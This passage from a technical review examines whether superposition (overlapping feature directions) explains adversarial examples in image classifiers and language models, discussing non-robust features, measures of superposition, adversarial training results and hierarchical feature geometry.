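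Overlap might still make the attack possible, and the experiments could have missed this for two plausible reasons. An attack of 2/255 may be strong enough to hide real differences that smaller attacks would reveal. The vulnerability may also come mostly from overlap in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't change. So far, the experiments show that overlap in the last layer affects which other classes an attack disturbs, but they don't show that it makes the attack possible.

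### The objection from deep, narrow networks

Huang and colleagues (2022) found that among networks with similar performance and the same number of parameters, deep and narrow ones were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Critics of the superposition account regard this as a serious problem for it, because if overlap causes vulnerability, one might expect networks with narrow layers to be more fragile.

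The reply is that a narrow layer need not hold more features per dimension, because a deep network can spread its features over many layers, each storing only what the next few steps use. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, they may have similar amounts of superposition even if their shapes differ. Critics answer that a narrower layer must pack the same information about an image more densely. That is true, but a narrow layer in a deep network may have less information to carry.

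Resolving the dispute requires knowing how many features each layer stores, which the comparison did not measure. Changing depth also changes the function the network can compute and how it trains. The finding is therefore weak evidence against overlap as a cause, but it does rule out using a layer's width as a measure of its superposition.

### Brittle patterns in the data

The main rival explanation concerns the training data more than how the network stores features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to see. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier uses those patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then fool the classifier by reversing only the faint patterns.

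Their definitions use "feature" more broadly than a direction in activation space. A feature here is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change to each input:

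E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second. For example, if the average agreement is 0.5 and an attacker can lower it by 0.7, it becomes −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. If the attacker can change the input by at most ε in L2 norm, the worst change lowers the agreement of a linear feature f(x) = w·x by ε times the length of w. A feature that multiplies small pixel differences by large weights is therefore especially vulnerable.

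To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost every label looked wrong. For example, they took a picture of a dog, chose "cat" as the target class, and changed the image slightly so that a standard classifier answered "cat". They added the changed image to the new training set with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

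In one training set, the target labels were random, so the visible content of an image carried almost no information about its new label. In the other, each class always received the same wrong label. A network that learned to predict these labels from the visible content would misclassify clean images and do worse than guessing. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a set of larger photographs sorted into a few broad classes.

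| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The new networks never saw a correctly labelled image in the usual sense, so the small changes were the only useful thing they could learn from. Those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class.

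Gabriel Goh questioned the result for random labels. An attack can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and because nothing else in that dataset predicts the label, a network may learn from this weak signal. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that this can happen but pointed to the training set with consistent wrong labels. In that set, the robust features of the original class remain strong and point to the wrong answer, so they should outweigh any weak signal from the target's robust features. The 43.7% accuracy from that set is therefore more important than the higher accuracy from random labels.

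Later replications found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with consistent wrong ones.

### Attacks that teach nothing

Other adversarial examples contain no such patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed attacks that fool one network but not others. He trained ten extra CIFAR-10 classifiers, which differed from the attacked network only in their random starting points. Each attack step lowered the sum of the attacked network's loss on the target class and the extra networks' average loss on the correct class. This favored changes that made the attacked network predict the target class while the other ten still predicted the correct one.

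Nakkiran's special attack worked nearly as often as an ordinary one, 98.6% of the time against 99.6% at the 8/255 limit. But its changes fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with consistent wrong labels. A network trained on ordinary attacks reached 23.7% accuracy on clean images, while one trained on the special attacks reached 2.5%. The second network had learned to recognize the visible object and give it the wrong label assigned in training, which it did on 75.9% of test images.

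Nakkiran concluded that standard attacks exploit features, but that bugs, errors specific to one trained network, are also plentiful. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that useful but brittle features would remain even if every bug were fixed, which Nakkiran's result does not contradict.

The frequency of bugs depends on the size of the attack. Crawford and colleagues measured this with a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and four copies trained from different starting points. For each successful attack, they computed how far the copies' average prediction moved, as a fraction of the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A fraction near 0 suggests a bug, because the average prediction barely moved. A fraction near 1 means that the attack moved it about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other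 class would.

With a limit of 1/255, 51% of successful attacks scored below 0.05 and 64% below 0.10. With the usual limit of 8/255, only 0.2% scored below 0.10. Bugs were also fragile. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes returned about 86% of attacks of Nakkiran's type to the correct class, whereas about 95% of ordinary attacks kept their target class.

These figures depend on the assumption that any attack transferring between networks must use a feature of the data. The toy experiments on transfer give a reason to doubt this, since attacks there transferred between networks with similar overlaps. The measure can identify errors specific to one network, but a high score could come from either brittle patterns in the data or interference that separately trained networks share.

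### Brittle pattern or brittle storage?

In principle, overlapping storage alone can make a robust pattern brittle. In the earlier example of 100 features in 20 dimensions, the best attack shifted one feature's readout by about 0.56, compared with 0.25 without overlap. Suppose that feature agrees with the label by 0.4 on average, and interference cancels out on ordinary inputs. After the worst attack, the feature itself still agrees with the label by 0.15, so the pattern is robust, but the agreement of the network's readout falls to −0.16.

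Stevinson and colleagues argue against the features account that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on how its direction lies relative to the directions that decide the class. The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues cannot settle whether the brittleness comes from the feature or from how the network stores it, because the network's readout of a feature is also a function of the input. The readout is useful on ordinary data and fails under attack, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even when the brittleness comes from storage. Nakkiran objected more generally that for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. The definition therefore describes the classifier as much as the dataset.

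The training experiments can separate the two cases better than the definitions can. Goh described a feature made of a useful, robust part and a useless, non-robust part, which is close to a robust feature plus interference. Engstrom and colleagues reasoned that if attacks exploited only such features, an attack would reverse the useless part and leave the robust part pointing to the original class. A new network trained on the attacked images with consistent wrong labels would then learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label and fail on clean images. It did not fail, so at least some of the patterns that standard attacks change must be useful in themselves.

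Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from mislabelled attacks because the attacks contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful for real images. This modifies Goh's picture, in which the interfering features are useless. The toy classification task shows how this could work, since the best attack from class j to class k includes a slight rise in the real evidence for k. With random labels, that rise is enough for a new network to learn something true.

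The explanation is less convincing when the wrong labels are consistent. The original evidence for j is still much stronger than the added evidence for k, and it predicts the assigned wrong label every time. A new network should therefore rely on the evidence for j, unless the small changes have an outsized effect inside that network too. Shared overlaps might have that effect, but Gorton and Lewis offer this as an interpretation and did not test it. Repeating the experiment in a toy network with known overlaps would be a natural test. For now, the result with consistent wrong labels is the best evidence that some brittleness lies in the patterns themselves and not only in how networks store them.

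Other results make it hard to attribute all of the brittleness to the data. Ilyas and colleagues also built a "robust" training set. They paired each training image with a randomly chosen starting image, then altered the starting image until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. The altered image received the training image's label and should have contained mainly the features that the adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on the new set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that removing brittle patterns from the data removes much of the vulnerability.

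When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, the benefit held for small attacks and vanished for larger ones:

| Training | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Most of the successful 8/255 attacks on the network trained on "robust" images also affected its copies, so Crawford and colleagues concluded that it had gone back to using brittle features. They argue that a dataset does not fully determine which features a network learns, because features also depend on how the network processes the input. If they are right, whether a pattern in a dataset is robust or brittle depends on the network.

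*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Its experiments tested robust and non-robust features on networks trained by self-supervision, where the training task comes from the images themselves rather than from labels. Robust features worked almost as well as ordinary images, but non-robust features were hardly usable, even though they had been good enough for training with labels. Attacks made against networks trained one way also rarely worked on networks trained another way. Non-robust features therefore look more like shortcuts for one training method than general information about what the images show.

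These results are consistent with a mixed explanation, in which some patterns are faint and easily reversed, and compressed storage makes both these and sturdier patterns easier to attack. They do not show that overlap is the part of the processing that matters for attacks.

### Language models

Language models represent far more possible features than they have dimensions, so interference should be visible in them. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for it in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, in *Signal in the Noise*. They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of latents whose directions overlap but whose machine-written descriptions have little in common. They then steered the model by adding one latent's direction to the activations as it ran, and measured whether the predicted next words shifted towards the other latent's topic.

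The predictions shifted, and they shifted more when the overlap was larger, even after a statistical correction for similarity between the descriptions. The effect was generally much weaker in GPT-2-Small. Steering instead with gradients computed from each latent's typical words had roughly ten times as strong an effect, but that effect hardly depended on the overlap between the latents, so it is weaker evidence that interference is the cause.

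In the test closest to an attack on the input, Gong and colleagues placed short pieces of text in front of a prompt. They chose text that strongly activates the overlapping latents in the small models and tried it on larger ones. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, text linked to place names by high overlap brought a place name into the 30 most likely next words 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random text. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, text with high overlap brought up numbers 29.9% of the time, but text with low overlap did so 30.6% of the time. Several other topics showed no clear transfer.

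The paired latents may also be related. A language model was asked which of two pairs was more related, with the pairs matched for how similar their descriptions were. It chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time, so some of the apparent interference may reflect real associations that the short descriptions miss. More importantly, steering changes the model's activations directly, and added text visibly changes the prompt. Neither tests whether a small change that preserves the right answer makes the model give a wrong one. The work is evidence that overlapping directions affect each other in language models, but it does not show that overlap explains attacks on these models.

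### Sufficient, necessary or common?

The toy task supports the claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but one of Nakkiran's examples suggests that it is not necessary. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. A simple linear rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. After the network had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image.

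The correct rule needs only one feature, brightness, which does not have to share a dimension with any other feature. The network became vulnerable because it memorised wrong labels, and it stayed robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Superposition is not needed to explain this result, although one could argue that the memorised images are themselves features packed into shared directions.

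It is harder to say how often overlap causes attacks to succeed. Stevinson and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on millions of labelled photographs and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 with the same narrow bottleneck, reaching nearly 100% accuracy. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between training runs. In the networks trained only on CIFAR-10, similar classes such as cats and dogs had ended up close together every time. Pretrained classifiers, the kind people mostly use, may therefore lack the shared arrangement that was supposed to explain why attacks transfer.

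Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, and they add evidence that sparse autoencoders reconstruct robust ResNet-18 networks more easily. They acknowledge that there is no way to change superposition directly in a real model, so they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability it causes. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude only that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability. They consider it unresolved whether the mechanism is necessary or widespread in deep networks.

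## Does making a network robust reduce the overlap?

If overlapping features make a network easy to fool, a network trained to resist attacks should have less overlap. Nobody can yet remove superposition from a full-sized network to see whether it becomes more robust, but researchers can do the reverse: make a network more robust through adversarial training and see whether superposition falls. In toy networks, it does. In image classifiers, two groups using different measures reached opposite conclusions, so the dispute is largely about what those measures capture.

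### Measuring superposition

The most direct measure of overlap is what Shi and colleagues call the packing degree. It is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a chosen accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. Calculating it requires knowing the true features, so studies of adversarial training use three substitutes.

The simplest substitute works only in toy networks, where each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of a known feature. Square every entry of W, add the squares, and divide by the number of hidden dimensions. A stored feature usually has a direction of length about one, and an ignored feature has a direction of length about zero, so the sum of squares is roughly the number of stored features. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the measure can reach about 5. (The formula in Gorton and Lewis divides by n, their symbol for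 the 100 features, but only division by the 20 hidden dimensions gives features per dimension. The slip does not affect comparisons between their networks.)

This measure depends on the lengths of the directions, not on the angles between them. If training shortened every direction by 10%, the measure would fall by 19%, even though the network still stored the same features at the same angles.

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis use the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to estimate superposition. They fix the number of latents that can be active at once and measure how much of the activations the SAE fails to reproduce. More superposition should mean more features in total and more active features per input, and so a larger error. But the error could also fall because the activations vary along fewer directions, although Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than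 reduced superposition. Suppose the activations of one layer vary along 8 perpendicular directions and those of another along 100. Neither layer has any superposition, but an SAE with 8 active latents can reproduce the first exactly and the second only roughly.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead count features by how evenly an SAE's activity is spread over its latents. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. The entropy of the shares, and the number of effective features F, are then

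H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and F = exp(H(p))

If k latents have equal shares, F equals k, and uneven shares make F smaller. The measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. The table, calculated for this reference, shows three cases with four latents and two neurons.

| Shares of total activation | F | F/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
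| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

In the middle row, H = 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 × ln 8 = 1.213, and exp(1.213) = 3.36.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. The last row shows why this is only approximate. If its four latents stand for four independent features, a layer needs four perpendicular directions to keep them apart, however weak or rare three of them are. With two neurons the features must overlap, even though F/N is well below 1. F/N can also be too high. The four equal latents in the first row could come from just two perpendicular features that take both positive and negative values, since a latent cannot be negative and each sign needs its own. F/N would then be 2 without any superposition.

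F also depends on how the SAE was trained. Bereska and colleagues varied the number of latents from half to 16 times the number of neurons, on a task with few meaningful features. As they added latents, F levelled off when the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more, but kept rising when it was 0.01 because the SAE split single features into finer pieces. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings.

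Even with identical settings, the comparison may be unfair if adversarial training changes the size of the activations. The reconstruction error grows with the square of that size, but the penalty grows only in proportion to it. Halving the activations therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient, which can set weak latents to zero and lower F.

F/N did well in a test on 100 toy networks, where the correct value could be calculated from the networks' own weights. F/N calculated from an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. The squared weight norm failed the same test, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when applied to the SAE's weights, while the correct range was about 1 to 4.

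### Toy networks after adversarial training

To test how robustness affects superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of their toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the robust networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. The average overlap between two different features, taken from the entries of WᵀW, was about half as large. Unlike in ordinary networks, attacked inputs activated about as few features as clean ones.

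Unlike their earlier experiment, this comparison keeps the data the same and changes only the training.

The halved overlap could still have three causes. Each entry of WᵀW is the product of two direction lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The average would halve if the angles moved close enough to 90 degrees, if every direction became 29% shorter, or if the network dropped 29 of its 100 features, which would set all their entries to zero. Gorton and Lewis found that robust networks kept very similar patterns of overlap to ordinary ones, which suggests that changes in the angles are not the main cause.

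They also found that robust networks were often harder to fool than their features per dimension would predict, which fits their conjecture that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training changes the biases, which can suppress false activations but are not included in that measure. The experiment shows that adversarial training lowers superposition, but not how much of the added robustness comes from this, because the training changes a network in several ways at once.

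### Opposite results in image classifiers

For real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 classifiers, ranging from ordinary to highly robust, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error, whether 8, 16 or 32 latents could be active. They rescaled the activations first, so a difference in overall size cannot explain the result. The layer widths in the paper (256 to 2,048) are those of the larger ResNet-50, so it is unclear which architecture they used.

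They also counted how many latents clean and attacked images activate. In the last of the network's four stages, clean images activated 126 on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351. Images attacked with a weaker one-step method activated only 128. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences between clean and attacked images. The correction does not affect the reconstruction results.

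If attacks work through interference, one would expect the increase under PGD. But the SAE may activate more latents on any unusual input, and the paper does not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size.

Bereska and colleagues tested the same prediction with their count of effective features, F, and found that adversarial training can either raise or lower it. They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), with two to ten classes, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how F changed relative to ordinary training.

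| Network and task | Change in effective features |
|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | rise, up to double |
| Small networks, three classes | rise under weak attacks, then fall under strong ones |
| Small networks, ten classes | fall, by up to 60% |
| One hidden layer of 8 units, digits | fall for any number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, digits | rise, even with ten classes |
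| ResNet-18, early layers | fall, by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, late layers | rise, up to fourfold |

They explain the pattern by comparing the task's difficulty with the network's capacity. In the abundance regime, the task is easy or the network is large, so the network has room for extra features that help it resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is small, and adversarial training leaves fewer features, which may overlap less. ResNet-18 fits this account in one respect, since the growth in its late layers vanished when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

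The account does not fit all the results. Some two-class networks had fewer effective features than three-class ones, and Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for the rise and fall at three classes. The trend with width in ResNet-18 is based on only four widths. Still, the measure both rose and fell under the same SAE settings, which is good evidence against the prediction that robust networks always have fewer features.

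The two groups disagree less than it seems. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, and their ResNet-18 networks had to separate 1,000 classes. Both look like cases of scarce capacity, where Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features.

F can also grow without more overlap. Bereska and colleagues report the results of adversarial training as ratios to an ordinary network's, and an ordinary classifier may leave most of its dimensions unused, as Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 transformers did. Suppose a late layer has 512 channels and adversarial training raises F from 40 to 160. F has grown fourfold, but the layer still has room for 160 perpendicular directions. The growth in late layers might therefore come from using spare dimensions, with no increase in superposition. Testing this would require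 measuring the angles between features as well as counting the features.

### Which features does a robust network drop?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes an explanation for why features per dimension fall in the toy networks. On this account, adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, the predictive but easily reversed patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. The network then has fewer features to store, so it needs less superposition.

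The experiments used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, and a feature counted as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. Robust networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, but Elimadi chose those levels from the range where this difference appears. When features were more common, both types of network dropped most of them, and when features were very rare, both kept them all.

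The more striking result comes from data with two built-in groups of features. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0, labeling them robust, and those of the other 70 by 0.2, labeling them non-robust. At every level of sparsity, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and kept all 30 robust ones. At the two levels where features were rarest, the ordinary network dropped none. Adversarial training therefore does more than shorten the directions in these networks.

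The result is less informative about non-robust features than the name suggests, because the two groups differ only in size. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input length, and the 30 strong features account for almost all of that length. Calculated from the published settings, this limit is roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. At the sparsest setting, about seven weak features are active on a typical input, with a combined length of about 0.5, so the attacker could erase all of them at once without reaching the limit.

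Under such an attack, the input no longer contains reliable information about the weak features, so storing them helps little and takes up space that the strong ones could use. Ignoring them also adds little to the loss. Because the loss squares errors, an error proportional to a feature's size counts (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times as much for a strong feature as for a weak one.

A pattern is non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense partly because it is small relative to the attack. But their features also had to predict a label, and this task has no labels. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features too small to survive the attack, but not that image classifiers discard brittle patterns that help them classify. A closer test would make weak and strong features equally useful for predicting a class.

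Elimadi also argues that the dropped features were harmful to keep because they interfered more with the others. The evidence is hard to interpret because the paper defines interference through WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 table with one row per hidden unit, but then averages the row totals separately over kept and dropped features. Those averages require WᵀW, which measures overlap between features and has 100 rows, one per feature. Elsewhere the paper describes comparing the columns of W, so the formula may be a mistake and the calculation may have used the right table.

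Even with the right table, the measure would have two problems. The paper rescales W before comparing directions, but the direction of a vector shorter than 0.01 may be little more than an artifact of training. The total also adds positive and negative overlaps, so large overlaps of opposite sign can cancel even though an attacker can exploit both.

Dropping features does make a large difference to the overlap that remains. Shi and colleagues give the lower limit: for d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least

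d(d − m)/m

This lower limit on overlap is 400 for 100 features in 20 dimensions and 15 for 30 features. If both sets are evenly spread, going from 100 features to 30 reduces the largest shift an attack can cause in one readout from 2.24 times the attack's size to 1.22 times. A network that stores 100 features with directions of length one cannot get below 400 by rearranging them, so it has to drop or weaken some to go lower.

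An older theory describes a way to reduce interference without losing features. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies networks with one hidden layer whose inputs are sparse combinations of hidden features. It proves that, in this setting, ordinary training leaves each neuron's weights with a main component that matches useful features, plus a small mixture of many others. The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change the input in the direction of the mixture so that many small contributions add up. Adversarial training mostly removes the mixtures and keeps the main components.

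The mixtures lie in the weights of individual neurons, so they differ from overlap between stored features, though an attacker exploits both in the same way. If adversarial training mainly purifies, a robust network should keep its useful features and read each one more cleanly, but if it mainly drops features, the network should lose some information even on clean inputs. Elimadi's toy networks clearly drop features, but they have far too few dimensions to store all their features cleanly. A network with spare dimensions could purify more.

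### Evidence from newer networks

Two 2026 studies extend the SAE test to other networks, and both again find that more robust networks are easier to reconstruct. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) improved adversarial training with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. They used it to generate extra training images, and they also trained the classifier to represent an attacked image similarly to how the diffusion model internally represents the original. On ImageNet, each addition made the classifier more robust and lowered the SAE's error.

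In a separate analysis on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues counted how many principal components of the representation a robust classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Matching the generator's representations raised the number from 14 to 42 without generated images and from 11 to 15 with them. Generated images alone lowered it from 14 to 11. This is some evidence against the idea that SAE error falls only because robust networks use fewer dimensions, since matching lowered the error but seems to spread information over more dimensions. But the SAE results and the component counts come from different networks and datasets, so the comparison is indirect.

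Evidence from language models gives less support for SAE error as a measure of superposition. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, once normally and six times with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens. In the most robust version that passed the study's checks, an attack raised the loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 in the normally trained version. The SAE's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower in the robust version than in the normally trained one.

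Adversarial training also made the activations easier to compress, with more of their variance concentrated in the leading principal components. Elimadi treats this as independent support for the SAE result, since it is another sign that the representation became simpler. It does not show that the features overlap less, because more concentrated variance could lower the SAE's error by itself. Two of the robust versions were almost equally hard to attack, with loss increases of 0.494 and 0.495, but their SAE errors differed by 0.019, compared with a total drop of only 0.027 from the normal version to the most robust one. SAE error therefore seems to depend on details of the training as well as on robustness.

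In the same study, Elimadi tested whether robust models compute in a simpler way. The task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Elimadi ranked the connections between the model's components by importance and counted how many were needed to reproduce a given share of the model's performance.

| Share of performance reproduced | Connections, normal training | Connections, adversarial training |
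|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The thresholds exaggerate part of the difference. With 1,000 connections, the robust model reached 91% and the normal one 87%, but this gap of four percentage points became a fourfold gap in the number of connections needed to reach a threshold. The robust model's advantage at 95% is larger and appeared in every robust version. This suggests that adversarial training left less of the computation spread over many weak connections. That would fit reduced entanglement, but the result does not measure overlap directly.

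Changes inside a network can also be a poor guide to its robust accuracy. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained small digit classifiers against three one-step attacks and tested each against its own attack. The networks that lost the least accuracy had the representations that moved furthest on average across the three attacks. Much of this reversal comes from differences in the attacks' strength. At the same nominal limit, the attack used on those networks lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while another lowered it by 23.2. Studies that relate robustness to overlap therefore need attacks of comparable strength.

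### What robustness costs now

Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples, there is an unavoidable trade-off between robustness and capacity. Superposition lets a network act like a much larger one, so a network that gives it up to become robust also loses some capacity. Adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained ones, but recent training methods have narrowed the gap.

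In Bunzel's comparison of CIFAR-10 classifiers, the most robust one misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary one. The two classifiers differ in more than adversarial training, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much that training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The robust classifier still gets about a quarter of images wrong under attack.

Huang and colleagues report results that show how the balance has shifted. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack perturbations of up to 8/255.

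| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| + matching the generator's representations | WideResNet-34-10 | 89.2% | 57.7% |
| Adversarial training, 50 million generated images | Vision transformer | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| + matching the generator's representations | Vision transformer | 95.1% | 72.0% |

Clean and robust accuracy both increase down the table. The architecture changes halfway, but both accuracies also improve within each pair, where only the training method differs. Harder datasets leave far more room for improvement. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy in the study was 56.4%, with 76.3% on unaltered images, even though perturbations were limited to only 4/255.

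A trade-off may still exist for an optimally trained network of fixed size. These results show that current networks have not reached that point, so the clean accuracy they lose does not directly measure the loss caused by reducing superposition. The pattern of losses was different in the language model, GPT-2 Small. All six robust versions still chose the correct name at least 99.4% of the time, but on a second task, predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.44 in the most robust version. A single accuracy figure can therefore miss abilities that adversarial training weakens.

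## Why are nested features easy to confuse or miss?

Adversarial training can reduce overlap by making a network drop features, but some features overlap because of what they mean. "Spaniel" and "terrier" both imply "dog", so their directions can share a part even in a network with spare capacity. This overlap can lead a network to confuse or blend sibling features. It can also lead an SAE to misidentify nested features that the network represents cleanly.

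### A child as its parent plus a residual

A language model assigns an output vector to every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it scores each candidate by the dot product of that vector with the final representation of the text. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, used these vectors to work out how a model could represent nested concepts. They require that adding the vector for "animal" to the representation makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between narrower concepts, such as "mammal" and "bird". They prove that the animal vector must then be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. A child's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a perpendicular residual:

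mammal = animal + residual

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) write "corgi" as "dog" plus "corgi, given dog" in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. The vectors for these two parts are at right angles after whitening, a linear transformation that gives the output vectors equal variance in every direction.

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in the model Gemma-2B. The cosine between parent and residual was close to zero, as predicted. Moving the representation from "plant" towards "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by an average of 5.1. The scores of reptile words relative to mammal words changed by an average of only 0.06, although individual word pairs varied by about 1.2.

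The right angles may be weak evidence about what the model learned. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern for categories of unrelated words and for untrained output vectors. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular output vectors of length one, and we call three of them "bleggs". The average of those three vectors is perpendicular to the difference between any one of them and the average, so the invented category passes the test. (The post uses the sum of the three, for which this relation fails, but the average supports the same point.) Whitening pushes output vectors towards this perpendicular arrangement, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

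Park and colleagues addressed part of this objection with controls. They shuffled the output vectors among the tokens and estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The right angles remained in the real model but not in the shuffled one. Siblings also had similar vectors in the real model and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. The similarity between siblings, which determines how easy they are to confuse, therefore reflects what the model learned. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence covers only the output layer and concepts that fit in one token, which leaves out cases such as "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player.

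### How close siblings are

Let the parent direction p be a unit vector, and let each child be p + αr, where the residual directions r are unit vectors perpendicular to p and to each other. Two siblings share only p, so their dot product is 1. Each has squared length 1 + α², so their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + α²). They differ only in their residuals, so the distance between them is α√2.

| Residual size α | Cosine between siblings | Distance between siblings | Shift to the midpoint |
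|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

With α = 0.5, a shift of just over 0.35 in the representation is enough to make one sibling look more like the other. For two unrelated features of the same length, at right angles to each other, the shift would have to be 0.79.

Reading the residuals instead of the whole child vectors removes the overlap, because the residuals are perpendicular, but it doesn't move the siblings apart. An attacker can still lower one residual by 0.25 and raise the other by 0.25, for the same total shift of 0.35. A better choice of directions makes a representation easier to interpret, but the network becomes more robust only if the residuals grow or if changes to the input move them less.

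Whether confusing two siblings matters depends on the task. The shift from one sibling to the other is perpendicular to p, so it doesn't change the parent's readout. Mistaking a spaniel for a terrier is therefore harmless when a classifier only has to tell dogs from cats, but mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can be fatal even though the readout for "mushroom" is still correct. Robust accuracy on fine-grained labels gives a swap between two breeds of dog the same weight as a swap between a dog and a lorry, so it can make a network look worse than it is for coarser uses.

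### Neurons that average over subgroups

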